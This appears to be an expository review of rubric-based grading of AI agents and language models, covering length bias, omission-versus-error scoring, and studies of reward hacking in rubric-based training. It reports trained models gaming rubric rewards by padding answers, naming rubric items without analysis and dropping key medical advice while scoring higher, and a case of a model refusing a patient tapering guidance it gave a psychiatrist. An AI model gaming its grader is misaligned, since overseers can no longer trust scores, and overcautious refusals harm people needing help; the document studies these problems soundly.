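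One of the highest-scoring essays gave the date of the battle as 14 February 1066 instead of 14 October and overstated how weak Harold's army was. One of the lowest-scoring essays had no factual errors but was very short.

The marking of pupils' writing offers a close parallel to the missing renewal dates. A strict rubric penalizes a pupil who gives a wrong date but not one who leaves the date out, even if neither knows it. No More Marking argues that such rubrics encourage short, basic writing, because pupils and teachers learn to avoid risks. It proposes testing facts in a separate quiz, where everyone has to answer the same questions.

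The evidence covers only part of that argument. The correlation fits the idea that ambitious essays contain more errors and counts against the simpler view that more errors mean a weaker writer. But its size is not given, and the markers may have rewarded fluent prose without noticing the mistakes. The claim about short writing rests on the company's experience with prescriptive rubrics, not on an experiment. The marking in this assessment was also holistic, which left markers free to forgive errors, so the essays don't show how much a strict rubric would have taken off.

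Language models trained on rubric rewards show a similar rise in errors without the expected penalty. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that responses grew much longer during training and contained more incorrect claims. Yet the share of absence-based criteria they met was not associated with length, most likely because the rubrics did not name most of the new errors. A longer answer loses points for its extra mistakes only if a criterion covers them, which limits how often thorough work can score lower in practice.

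### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons isolates the effect. The direct test is to grade the same output before and after removing parts that are correct but incomplete.

A researcher could test this with the report on ten supplier contracts by deleting the entries for contracts 7 and 9, which are accurate but undated, and asking the judge to grade the shorter report without mentioning the edit. The score should stay the same on the three criteria used earlier. It should rise if the rubric also required the notice period of every contract listed and only those two entries lacked one.

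The deleted parts must be correct, even if incomplete. Removing a false statement should raise a score, but that would not be evidence about omissions. The researcher would also have to choose the parts without looking at the rubric, perhaps by asking people who need the report which entries they would want included.

Two further copies would help to interpret the result. In one, the researcher deletes two *complete* entries of similar length. If that raises the score too, the judge probably just prefers shorter reports. In the other, the researcher fills in the missing dates. A sensible rubric should score this copy above the original, and the difference is the proper penalty for the missing information. If the copy without the incomplete entries also scores above the original, the rubric is rewarding the agent for hiding its gaps.

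Verdicts on individual criteria would be more informative than the total score. If conditional criteria cause the problem, they should change from failed to met after the deletion, while affirmative and completeness criteria should stay the same or get worse. If the judge instead adds its own requirements, verdicts would change on criteria that do not mention the deleted material.

A researcher could test a reversal between two models with a similar edit, cutting the more thorough model's output down to the parts both models attempted and then grading both outputs again. For Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this would mean keeping only the experiments that both reported. If the more thorough model then scores higher, its extra coverage had put it behind. If it still scores lower, it was less accurate on the shared work, and the original ranking was fair in that respect.

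A researcher who edits a paper this way to remove an experiment also has to remove it from the code and logs, or the judge may find a new mismatch and fail the submission for that. The judge's grades can also vary when it grades the same submission again. On a sample of 52 submissions to *Into the Unknown*, four repeated judgments by GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade 86.5% of the time, so the researcher would need to grade the unedited version several times to know how much scores vary without any edit.

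Grading time is not a major obstacle. The nine agents took about 1,943 hours to produce their 135 submissions, and judging them took 63 hours.

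## Rubrics that reward more content instead

Nobody appears to have run that experiment. Researchers have most often measured the opposite bias, in which longer answers earn higher rubric scores and models trained on those scores learn to write more.

### Why most criteria ask for content

Someone writing a rubric for the report on ten supplier contracts can list what the report should contain, such as ten renewal dates and ten notice periods. Listing everything the agent might get wrong is much harder. It could invent an eleventh contract, misread a clause or bury an urgent deadline under pages of background.

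*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests that rubrics mostly reward content because most of their weight is on criteria that check whether something is present. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. About half of all the weight went to specific assertions, such as a statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. HealthBench is less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones.

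On rubrics like these, more coverage should nearly always raise the score. By the reversal condition worked out earlier, even if a response broke every absence-based criterion as soon as it included anything, adding content would still raise the score if the response met about 10% of the presence-based criteria it attempted, or about 30% on HealthBench. Before any training, the small model in the study met 27.6% and 40.6% of them, respectively.

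The real margin may be narrower, because the classification has no category for conditional criteria. For example, the criterion "States the renewal date of every contract it lists" would probably count as presence-based because it requires a statement, even though an empty response meets it.

Judges also apply criteria about errors less consistently than criteria about content. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two model judges grade 989 financial reports by ten web-research agents. The judges agreed fairly well on whether a report contained a required piece of analysis, with a Cohen's κ of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Their median κ was only 0.16 on ten general rules about flawed arguments, such as overstated causal claims. Wang and colleagues kept those rules out of the main score. Other developers who want reproducible scores have the same reason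 to leave out criteria about errors.

### What a correlation with length can show

Sharma and colleagues compared the length of research reports with their scores on RESEARCHRUBRICS. The correlation was about 0.24 to 0.28 for the agents from Google and OpenAI, and lower for Perplexity's agent, which wrote the shortest reports. A correlation of 0.28 means length accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores.

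A comparison of two agents also shows longer reports scoring higher. Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words and scored 67.7%, while Perplexity's averaged about 1,800 words and scored 56.6%. Gemini gave 111 citations, 81% of them accurate, and Perplexity gave 31, 90% of them accurate. Gemini therefore scored higher despite having about seven times as many inaccurate citations (21 against 3), though it also had more accurate ones (90 against 28).

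Longer reports may score higher because they cover more criteria, or because the judge favors long text even when it checks one criterion at a time. Some prompts that call for long reports may also be easier to score well on. Sharma and colleagues think coverage explains most of the correlation, but say that settling the question would take experiments that vary length while keeping the information constant.

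Comparing answers to different prompts can hide a relationship as well as create one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found no apparent link between meeting more criteria and making more false claims when it pooled responses to all its prompts, because hard prompts had produced both low scores and many errors. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more criteria tended to contain more false claims.

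*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question. Longer answers scored higher, with median rank correlations between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74 across the six judges. But Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna had almost equal average scores (0.875 and 0.868), even though Sonnet 5's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230. If the judges had rewarded length itself, Sonnet 5 should have scored well ahead. This is good evidence that longer answers scored higher mostly because they covered more criteria, at least when answers were a few sentences long. The finding may not hold for a 7,000-word report, which has far more room for padding.

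Length and score can also be nearly unrelated. On *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), which grades image descriptions, length did not correlate significantly with score for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.08) and correlated weakly for Kimi K2.6 (0.17).

Even an experiment that controls length may not isolate its effect. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared pairs of outputs in which the better one was usually longer. To reverse the difference in length, the researchers had the model write new outputs to a set word count, then asked the same people to choose again. The researchers concluded that they still could not separate a preference for length from a preference for quality, because writing to a word count may change what an output says.

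A deduction for length has the same weakness. On HealthBench Hard, a more difficult part of HealthBench, the length adjustment in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* subtracts 7.84 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. After the adjustment, the medical model KMed-31B scores 25.25 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 41.21. Their answers averaged about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, so their unadjusted scores must have been about 41.7 and 38.9. The adjustment reverses the order of the two models. Whether that reversal is justified depends on what KMed-31B's extra 2,400 characters contained, but the formula treats useful advice and padding alike.

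The milder deduction on HealthBench Professional doesn't make very short answers a good strategy. *MDIA* (2026), a system of several medical agents, averaged a rubric score of 0.47 on answers under 2,000 characters and 0.68 on answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters. The shorter answers scored lower because they left out required content.

### Cutting and padding the same reports

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of content more directly by editing finished reports. They had built their rubrics from 3,079 Chinese financial reports written by professional analysts. Each rubric consists of analytical questions, such as which strengths distinguish an oil company from its competitors. Each question has required results, and each result has yes-or-no checks, such as whether the report names the competitors.

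The researchers took 30 reports, written by three agents on ten tasks, and deleted from each every passage that answered one chosen question. They report results for 27 of these questions. The average score on the affected questions fell from 0.64 to 0.21 under one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 under the other. Scores on questions that did not rely on the deleted text changed by about 0.03, roughly as much as when the judges graded an unedited report a second time. The judges were therefore responding to the missing analysis rather than to the shorter length.

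The researchers then made reports 40% longer by adding text on an unrelated subject, or repeated some of the paragraphs. Neither kind of padding had a detectable effect on scores. The average change was between 0 and 1.1 points out of 100, compared with grading the unedited report again.

This result is less conclusive than it looks. Across all the agents' reports, longer ones scored higher. Under one judge, that association predicts a gain of 3.1 points for 40% more text. The 95% interval for the effect of irrelevant text under the same judge extends to 3.2 points, so at the upper limit padding could explain the whole association. Wang and colleagues also did not test padding that stays on topic but has no substance. Agents would be more likely to write this kind, and judges' vacuous credit suggests that it might earn points.

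The deletions were also unlikely to reveal a penalty for incomplete work. They removed whole answers, but the experiment still needed would remove parts that are accurate but lack a detail. The rubrics contain little that could penalize such parts. A required result may have a negative criterion that cancels its credit if the report offers a poor substitute, such as comparing the company with an industry average instead of named competitors. Across 25,164 verdicts on these criteria, one judge found 262 violations and the other found 151. The scoring also does not include fact-checking, so a wrong figure in the right place earns the same credit as a correct one.

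### Training a model on its rubric score

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others, so the model can adapt to a rubric that determines the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions. The reward was the share of the rubric's weight that each response earned. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 92% of verdicts.

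| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Absence-based: claims are true | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence-based: forbidden content is absent | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average, and the number of incorrect claims rose. Among responses to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to have more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). These figures are consistent with the model making more mistakes mainly because it said more, although they don't establish the cause.

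As its responses grew, the model lost about 0.3 points of the total score on criteria against forbidden content and gained about 13 on presence-based criteria. If a rubric contained only these two types, the criteria against forbidden content would need about 70% of the weight to cancel the gain. That assumes the model would have changed in the same way under such a rubric, which is unlikely, since the rubric would have discouraged longer responses.

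The panel of stronger models also compared responses from before and after training. They chose the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The comparison without a rubric has its own bias, against longer answers. Its instructions required the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also tied factual correctness to the number of false claims, with the lowest score for five or more, so a response with three times as many claims and the same error rate would lose points. The fall in factual correctness may therefore reflect greater length more than a higher error rate. The lower scores for conciseness and relevance are harder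 to dismiss, since a patient has to find the important advice among everything else.

A better judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The overall quality of the medical responses, judged without a rubric, fell by 0.95 points with the better judge and by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini gave the reward. With GPT-4o-mini, the responses also grew to about four times their original length.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

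*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a sharper split by grading the same medical answers on two sets of criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on a weighted sum of rubric criteria. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the rubrics used in training. The other set, consensus criteria written by physicians, measures whether an answer gets the main decision right for the particular user.

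| Judge | Coverage, before and after training | Physicians' criteria, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6 → 32.1 | 54.1 → 26.0 |
| Doubao-lite | 38.1 → 55.8 | 78.0 → 69.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not reported | 33.7 → 14.4 |

Scores on the physicians' criteria fell by 8 to 28 points, depending on which of the three judges graded them. The smallest fall came from Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same model family as the judge that gave the training reward. Doubao-lite passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria before training and about 45% after. The trained model seems to have learned to write answers that this family of judges accepts.

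The average answer grew from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One was that the answer not bury the advice to seek care in verbose text. A two-sentence answer could hardly fail that criterion, so adding content exposed the answer to a penalty. The penalty is fair because a worried parent may never reach the advice.

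The untrained model's 54.1 may also be misleading, because the paper attributes it to conservative answers that leave most of the detailed requirements unmet. Some of the later fall may have come from losing the credit it got for saying little. But more content doesn't have to lower the score. When the researchers trained the same model to imitate example answers that had scored well on rubrics, its score on the physicians' criteria rose to 66.3 and its coverage rose by about 9 points.

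To see what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the reward changed.

| Edit | Change in reward (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that no criterion asks for | +22.7 |
| Name an item from the rubric without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
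| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

An answer could drop its most important advice, mention one more rubric item and score about 6 points higher. The large gain for material that no criterion asks for is odd. The judge probably counted this material toward criteria that it only partly met.

Length alone doesn't explain the result. When the researchers repeated the training with a lower maximum response length, answers were 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. Changing how the rubric combined its criteria helped more. The researchers grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them, which raised the score to 34.9 with the wording unchanged. When they also rewrote each group as a single description with an explicit condition for failure, the score rose to 36.8 and coverage reached 35.0. That recovers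 a little over a third of the loss. The answers still averaged 9,800 characters, since a model can keep earning points by satisfying more groups.

On four general criteria, including one against redundant material, training lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The paper has no firm explanation for the gain in writing.

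Judges without a rubric also disagreed about whether completeness was worth the extra length, so removing the rubric leaves that choice to the judge. The judges compared 300 pairs of science answers, each with one answer from before training and one from after. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answer in 262 pairs and the untrained model's in 3, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the trained model's in 15 and the untrained model's in 151.

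### What each mix of criteria teaches

A rubric with mostly affirmative criteria favors the output that mentions the most required items. A model trained on it learns to add items, whether or not it can discuss them properly, and to accept errors that no criterion covers. Both training studies found this pattern in medicine, where most of the rubric criteria were affirmative. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes dropping a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't rely on a fixed template. But random removal leaves the average mix of criteria unchanged, so the model would still be rewarded for adding content.

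A rubric favors omission if conditional criteria and prohibitions carry most of the weight and coverage earns few points. By the earlier arithmetic, a model trained on such a rubric would learn to leave out any part it might get wrong. Neither training study used a rubric like this, and such rubrics seem to be rare.

Completeness criteria, and groups of criteria that earn points only when an output meets all of them, reward finishing a nearly complete part more than starting a new one. Suppose a group has three criteria and the model meets each of them half the time, independently. Making one of the three certain raises the chance of earning the group's points from 12.5% to 25%. If the model already meets each of the other two 90% of the time, the same improvement raises the chance from about 41% to 81%. Training would push the model to complete the parts it has nearly mastered and would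 reward it little for attempting the hardest ones.

Many rubrics combine these types, and the weight given to each then determines which model ranks higher. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers, training raised Qwen3-4B's coverage score by 5.5 points and lowered its score on the physicians' criteria by 28.1. In a weighted average of the two scores, the trained model would beat the untrained one only if the physicians' criteria carried less than about 16% of the weight. When Doubao-lite graded the same answers, that threshold was about 68%. With equal weights, the trained model would therefore rank below the untrained one under DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grades but above it under Doubao-lite's.

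## Scoring methods that separate coverage from accuracy

Besides reweighting a rubric, a developer can change which model ranks higher by changing how the score treats work that an agent did not attempt. In the example with 100 supplier contracts, the stronger model listed 90 contracts and left out 9 renewal dates, while the weaker model listed 20 and left out 6, yet the weaker model scored higher. The table applies other scoring methods to the same two reports and to a blank one, assuming that every date the models gave is right.

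| Scoring method | Stronger model | Weaker model | Blank report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count untriggered checks as met (original) | 91 | 94 | 100 |
| Subtract the blank report's score | −9 | −6 | 0 |
| Leave out untriggered checks | 90% | 70% | No score |
| Count complete entries out of 100 | 81 | 14 | 0 |
| Combine precision and recall | 85% | 23% | 0% |
| Require at least 50 contracts | 91 | 0 | 0 |
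| Count missing and wrong dates separately | 19 missing, 0 wrong | 86 missing, 0 wrong | 100 missing, 0 wrong |

Only subtraction leaves the weaker model ahead. The other methods correct the order, but each has a cost.

### Scoring a blank report as zero

In MA-Bench, the military planning benchmark, a brief that meets no requirements and makes none of the listed mistakes scores 0. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues penalize mistakes in the same units as omissions, so in their worked example, a brief that makes a 9-point mistake and meets no requirements scores −0.56.

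Scores are easier to interpret when a blank brief gets zero. On a plain count of items right, a blank brief would get 12.5%, because 157 of the benchmark's 1,257 items name a mistake to avoid. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs, and a plain count would have given those nine some credit for avoiding mistakes that could only have appeared in the missing text. The researchers graded the nine as they stood, and the model averaged 0.428. Without them it scored 0.510, about level with Claude Opus 5.

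Subtracting a blank response's score from both models' scores can't change their order on one task. If the blank response scores b and the models score x and y, the gap between the models is (x − b) − (y − b) = x − y. In the contracts example, the blank report scores 100, so the models get −9 and −6.

Rescaling doesn't help either. The usual method divides by the points available above the blank response's score, and the MA-Bench formula divides by the rubric's positive points. Both are zero here. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source tool for grading with rubrics, has a separate formula for penalty-only rubrics. The score starts at 1 and falls by the share of penalty weight that the output incurs. If each undated contract carries a one-point penalty, the models score 0.91 and 0.94, the same result as before.

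Rescaling can change how models rank across several tasks, though not always for the better. Suppose a blank response scores 0 on one task and 80 on another. Model X scores 70 and 84, and Model Y scores 60 and 92, so X leads on average by 77 to 76. Rescaling the second task so that a blank response scores 0 turns 84 into 20 and 92 into 60, and Y then leads by 60 to 45. Rescaling magnifies differences on the tasks where a blank response scores well, which are the tasks where saying little earns the most points.

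### Leaving out checks that do not apply

A judge using Autorubric can answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The developer decides in advance whether to exclude such criteria from the score or give them a zero, partial or failing value. Rao and Callison-Burch provide this answer for submissions that give too little information, and a report that doesn't list contract 7 arguably gives too little to check that contract's date.

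If the score excludes untriggered checks, the stronger model gets 81 of 90 right and the weaker model 14 of 20. If those checks count as zero, the scores are 81 and 14 out of 100. The better choice depends on whether the company needed the missing contracts. A zero is fair for required work, but it would penalize an agent for leaving out an optional section.

Leaving out untriggered checks still rewards an agent for picking easy work, since a report on a single contract scores 100% if it gives the date. Under the original rule, listing another contract could never raise the score. Without the untriggered checks, it raises the expected score if the agent's chance of getting that contract right is above its current success rate. The stronger model, with a 90% success rate, would raise its expected score by adding a contract it has a 95% chance of getting right and lower it by adding one with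 an 85% chance.

This kind of score therefore needs to be reported with a coverage figure. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, leaves criteria unscored when the judge marks them as not evaluable. It reports how much of each component was scored and does not treat averages over different sets of criteria as evidence that a model improved. By that standard, the 90% and 70% in the contracts example aren't comparable, because they are based on different contracts. A fair comparison would use only the contracts that both models listed.

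The method also fails when one criterion covers many items. In the rent task from GDP.xlsx, the criterion about leased premises applies as soon as a response lists one correct tenancy. A response that lists nine tenancies and gets one wrong still fails that criterion, even if untriggered criteria are left out of the score. To fix this, the developer would have to write a separate check for each tenancy.

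*Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a method for testing interactive agents, has the same limitation. Its judge separately records whether a criterion's triggering situation occurred and whether the agent passed. But if the situation occurs several times, one material failure fails the criterion, so an agent that meets the situation more often has more chances to fail.

The method does have an advantage over grading a finished report because it creates the situations during the test, which gives the agent less control over which criteria apply to it. A company could do something similar by asking both agents for the renewal date of contract 7 after they submit their reports. This would show whether an agent can find the date, but not whether it would have included it without being asked.

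### Precision and recall

A measure called F1@K combines precision with recall, the share of the required statements that an output makes. *FactCorrector* (2026), a paper on correcting errors in long answers, gives the formula and credits it to a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues:

```
precision = S / n
recall    = S / K, up to a maximum of 1
F1@K      = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
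```

Here n is the number of statements in the response, S is the number of those statements that a knowledge source supports, and K is the number of supported statements needed for full recall. A response with no supported statements scores 0.

If each contract entry counts as a statement, and each complete entry as a supported one, we get the 85% and 23% in the table when K is 100. This stretches the definition, because an entry without a date is incomplete rather than false. If each date counts as a statement instead, both models have 100% precision, and every missing date lowers recall equally, whether or not the report lists the contract. This removes the conditional omission, because an agent can no longer hide a missing date by deleting the contract.

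The result depends on K. At K = 10, both models have full recall, so only precision affects the score. A model that listed 20 contracts and completed 19 would then beat the stronger model 97% to 95%, but at K = 100 it would score only 32%.

F1@K also counts any supported statement, needed or not. A report with a hundred true facts about two contracts would have full recall at K = 100. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead measures recall against reference facts extracted from documents retrieved for the question, and takes each fact's importance into account. The date of the company's largest contract could then count for more than the date of its stationery order.

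*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports that most research on long factual answers has measured only precision. It also criticizes precision and recall for treating an answer as a flat list of independent facts, with no way to express order or grouping. This criticism applies to contracts, where a renewal date is useless unless it is attached to the right contract.

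F1@K also encourages guessing. Until recall reaches its maximum, adding a statement raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1@K. The stronger model, which scores 85%, would gain by adding any entry more than 43% likely to be right, and the weaker model by adding any entry more than 12% likely to be right. A company that acts on the dates would probably prefer a blank to most of those guesses.

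Weighting mistakes by severity makes a dangerous guess lower the score more than a minor error does. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) does this for medical advice, using 100 cases based on real requests to specialists and 1,000 variants of them. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Recommending a harmful action lowers a system's precision, omitting a needed one lowers its recall, and severe errors count for more in both. Nearly all the models had worse recall than precision, and omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

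Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical system that recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the models they tested. Doing nothing came last because their benchmark counts an omission as harmful if the patient needed the action, whereas on τ-bench it would have outranked many working agents.

### A minimum before other points count

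A developer could score an output 0 unless it covers a minimum amount of the work. With a minimum of 50 contracts, the weaker model scores 0 and the stronger model still scores 91. If the minimum is 20 or lower, the weaker model still scores higher, 94 to 91. If the minimum is above 90, both models score 0.

Above the minimum, a model can still raise its score by listing fewer contracts. If the stronger model listed only 50 contracts at its usual accuracy, it would leave out about 5 dates and score 95, four points more than for its full report. It could also choose the 50 easiest, unless the task named the required contracts, such as the 50 on which the company spends most. A threshold is also a poor training reward for a weak model, because going from 10 contracts to 40 doesn't increase the reward.

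The closest published rule seems to be in *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), which tests whether models recognize what kind of problem a business situation presents. The rule requires specific content rather than a minimum amount of content. Each rubric has five mandatory criteria, and a response that fails any of them scores 0. One of the five covers basic facts from the files, such as stated figures and the people involved, so a blank response should always fail. A response that passes all five starts at 0.40 and can earn up to 0.60 more from ten criteria about depth and quality.

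Any threshold makes small disagreements between graders matter more. In the consulting study by Asthana and colleagues, one zero can be enough to reject a whole response. A response gets a zero for data integrity if it contains fabricated data, but a zero for format only if it is "unusable". The study's reviewers therefore raise a zero to a 1 when the grader's written reasons describe a lesser fault.

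### Removing criteria that silence can meet

Another remedy is to delete criteria that a blank response would meet. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts a rubric, adds criteria for anything it missed and then prunes the result. The pruning prompt flags prohibitions because "a response that says nothing automatically passes". But the system's guide to writing criteria encourages prohibitions for likely mistakes, so the system can add criteria that it later removes.

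The system also deletes a criterion if, on sample answers, a weak model's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points higher than a strong model's.

One of their examples concerns a friend who may be having anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Under a rubric written by physicians, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer scored 0.338 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's scored 0.208. Claude's answer also scored higher under the generated rubric until the system added a criterion against stating with certainty that the condition was or was not anaphylaxis. Claude's answer failed this criterion because it included the words "what you're describing is anaphylaxis", while Gemini's passed because it used "could be". Gemini's answer then led by 0.024. After pruning removed this criterion and some others, Claude's led by 0.056.

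In this documented case, a prohibition caused the answer that experts rated higher to score below a more hedged one. The case is a single pair chosen to illustrate the method, and Claude failed for being too definite, not for omitting a detail.

Pruning the same rubric also removed a criterion against inventing the friend's medical history, so an answer that made up a drug allergy would no longer lose points for it there. Tkachenko and colleagues argue that future answers are unlikely to contain flaws that none of the sample answers had, and that no rubric can list every possible mistake. Dropping such criteria is reasonable in a rubric meant for ranking typical answers, but it is risky for safety, where a rare mistake may matter most.

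The pruning prompt tells the model to keep necessary safety criteria, such as one against recommending unsupervised use of prescription drugs, and prohibitions that have no sensible positive wording. But the comparison of pass rates has no such exceptions. If a more capable agent breaks a rule more often because it gets further with the task, the criterion for that rule would look misaligned, and the system would delete it.

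In the contracts example, a blank report meets all 100 checks, so deleting every check that a blank report meets leaves nothing to score. Rewording each check as a requirement, such as "states the renewal date of contract 7", gives scores of 81 and 14. Rewording works less well for forbidden content. The prompt suggests replacing "Does not fabricate data" with a requirement to use the values provided, but a report could use those values and still invent an eleventh supplier. No positive criterion can establish that an agent did not delete a file or email a supplier without permission.

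Pruning had a small measured benefit. In the first round, it cut the average rubric from 31.0 to 26.7 criteria and raised the rank correlation with experts' rubrics from 0.395 to 0.408. If pruning removed a safety check that the experts' rubrics also lacked, this comparison would not show the loss.

Unreliable verdicts may be a better reason to remove prohibitions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared their judge with four military planners. Among 22 verdicts on critical mistakes, a majority of the planners found the mistake in about 2, and the judge found it in about 10. The wording may have confused both the planners and the judge, because a "pass" meant that the brief had made the mistake. The researchers later corrected 13 such items. Clearer wording would be worth trying before removing prohibitions.

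In another Rubricon example, a conditional criterion required any mention of the anesthetic lidocaine's status as an essential medicine to be correct. GPT-5.2's answer never mentioned this status, but the judge failed it anyway. Pruning deleted the criterion, whereas a "does not apply" verdict would have fixed the score and kept the check.

### Counting omissions and errors separately

In their study of cancer care, Zhang and colleagues report separate omission and error rates for each model. Omissions were more frequent than errors in 29 of the 30 models, with rates as high as 42.5%. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 7.4% errors and 7.1% omissions. Omissions were also more common in MA-Bench, where a keyword search of the judge's explanations attributed 60% of failed positive items to outright omission and under 2% to incorrect content, but could not classify 28%.

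In the cancer study, the patient's record determines which criteria apply before any model answers, so every model is scored on the same criteria. A model can lower its error rate by saying less, but any required content it leaves out counts as an omission. A rubric for the contracts could work the same way if the company's files, not the agent's report, determined which dates to check.

Even so, comparisons of error rates depend on which contracts are counted. Suppose the missing dates in the listed contracts had been wrong dates instead. The weaker model would have 6 errors and the stronger model 9. The weaker model would have a lower error rate across all 100 contracts (6% against 9%), but a much higher one across the contracts each model attempted (30% against 10%).

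Separate scores can show a tradeoff that a single score would hide. Zhang and colleagues gave 30 models the same patients with either a focused question or a checklist of what to cover. With the checklist, decision quality rose in 28 models, with a median gain of 2.17 points on a 100-point scale, but faithfulness to the patient's record fell in 28 and adherence to safety requirements fell in 19. In one case, the checklist led a model to grade a side effect, as required, but also to report an unconfirmed inflammation and recommend interrupting radiotherapy. Because the models, patients and rubrics stayed the same, this is some of the best evidence that asking a model to cover more can make it commit more errors.

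Measuring both omission and commission may take two judges. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested ways of grading AI-written clinical notes. Judges that listed the required facts and checked for each were the best at detecting omissions but the worst at detecting commissions. They scored 0.661 to 0.744 on pairs of notes that tested for commissions. An optimized prompt reached 0.978 and could still detect omissions, but it needs calibrating for each deployment. The paper recommends running a separate faithfulness judge alongside any judge that scores coverage.

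*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores harm from omissions and harm from commissions on separate scales. Its medical questions are designed so that caution conflicts with the patient's needs. In one, a patient asks how to taper off the sedative alprazolam with ten days' supply left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule in all five graded answers, but gave one every time a psychiatrist asked. Omission harm averaged 2.0 out of 4 for the patient's version and 0.2 for the psychiatrist's.

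A score for commissions alone would miss harm from omissions. Gringras argues that if training punishes harmful statements heavily and omissions barely at all, a model does best by refusing. But a separate omission score can miss the harm too. Claude Opus 4.6, following a detailed protocol, found harm from omission in 551 responses. The study's main judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave 477 of those an omission score of zero. Gringras attributes the gap to the main judge's rubric, which limits the penalty for a refusal that refers the patient to usable help elsewhere.

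IatroBench gives empty responses the worst omission score, but 85 of the 86 that GPT-5.2 produced had reached the limit on output length. Gringras therefore excluded GPT-5.2 from the main comparison. A scorer that records only "omission" can't distinguish a response that hit the length limit from one that withheld advice.

### When a thorough answer deserves the lower score

Maloo argues that a thin answer can be worth more than a thorough one with gaps, contrary to what all these methods assume. A non-specialist can see that an obviously incomplete answer needs more work, but may act on a polished answer that misses the central point.

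In one KWBench task, a manager needs a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer. The files show that the engineer once sued an employer and is the only person who maintains three critical systems. The plan could become evidence in a lawsuit, so a goal that depends on colleagues' cooperation would give the engineer an easy defense. Every leading model tested wrote a conventional plan with such goals and scored 0.

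A plan that fails any mandatory criterion scores 0. Without this rule, such a plan could score well, because responses that failed the mandatory criteria still met about half of the others. Under the same weights, a plan that met four of the five mandatory criteria and half of the rest would earn 0.62, while a plan that met all five and nothing else would earn 0.40. The rule reduces the first plan's score to 0, so the second ranks higher, as it should if one bad goal could lose the case.

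Maloo's results show that models often produce thorough work on the wrong problem, but KWBench does not test whether people are more likely to act on such work. The argument also applies better to some gaps than to others. A blank space beside contract 7 shows the reader that a date is missing. A gap is dangerous when the report hides it, for example by concluding that no contract renews this quarter when two of the dates are missing. A criterion could penalize that unsupported conclusion without penalizing the other 81 entries.

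The rule also somewhat favors shorter responses. Of the 1,131 mandatory criteria in KWBench, 28% test whether the response avoids a specific trap. A plan with ten goals has more chances to include a bad one than a plan with three. This is probably a fair reason to prefer the shorter plan when the document may end up in court.

### Matching the score to its use

A company that needs all 100 renewal dates should choose a model by its recall against the full list and also report its precision. If nobody will check the report before acting on it, requiring every critical item for a pass is safer than using an average score. If an employee will check it, the company should also count missing and wrong dates separately, because the employee can see a blank in the report but has to open the contract to find a wrong date.

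Researchers can measure how accurately a model does the work it attempts by leaving out untriggered checks, as long as they report coverage and compare models on the same items. A true zero is most useful for interpreting a single model's score, because it shows how much of it the model earned.

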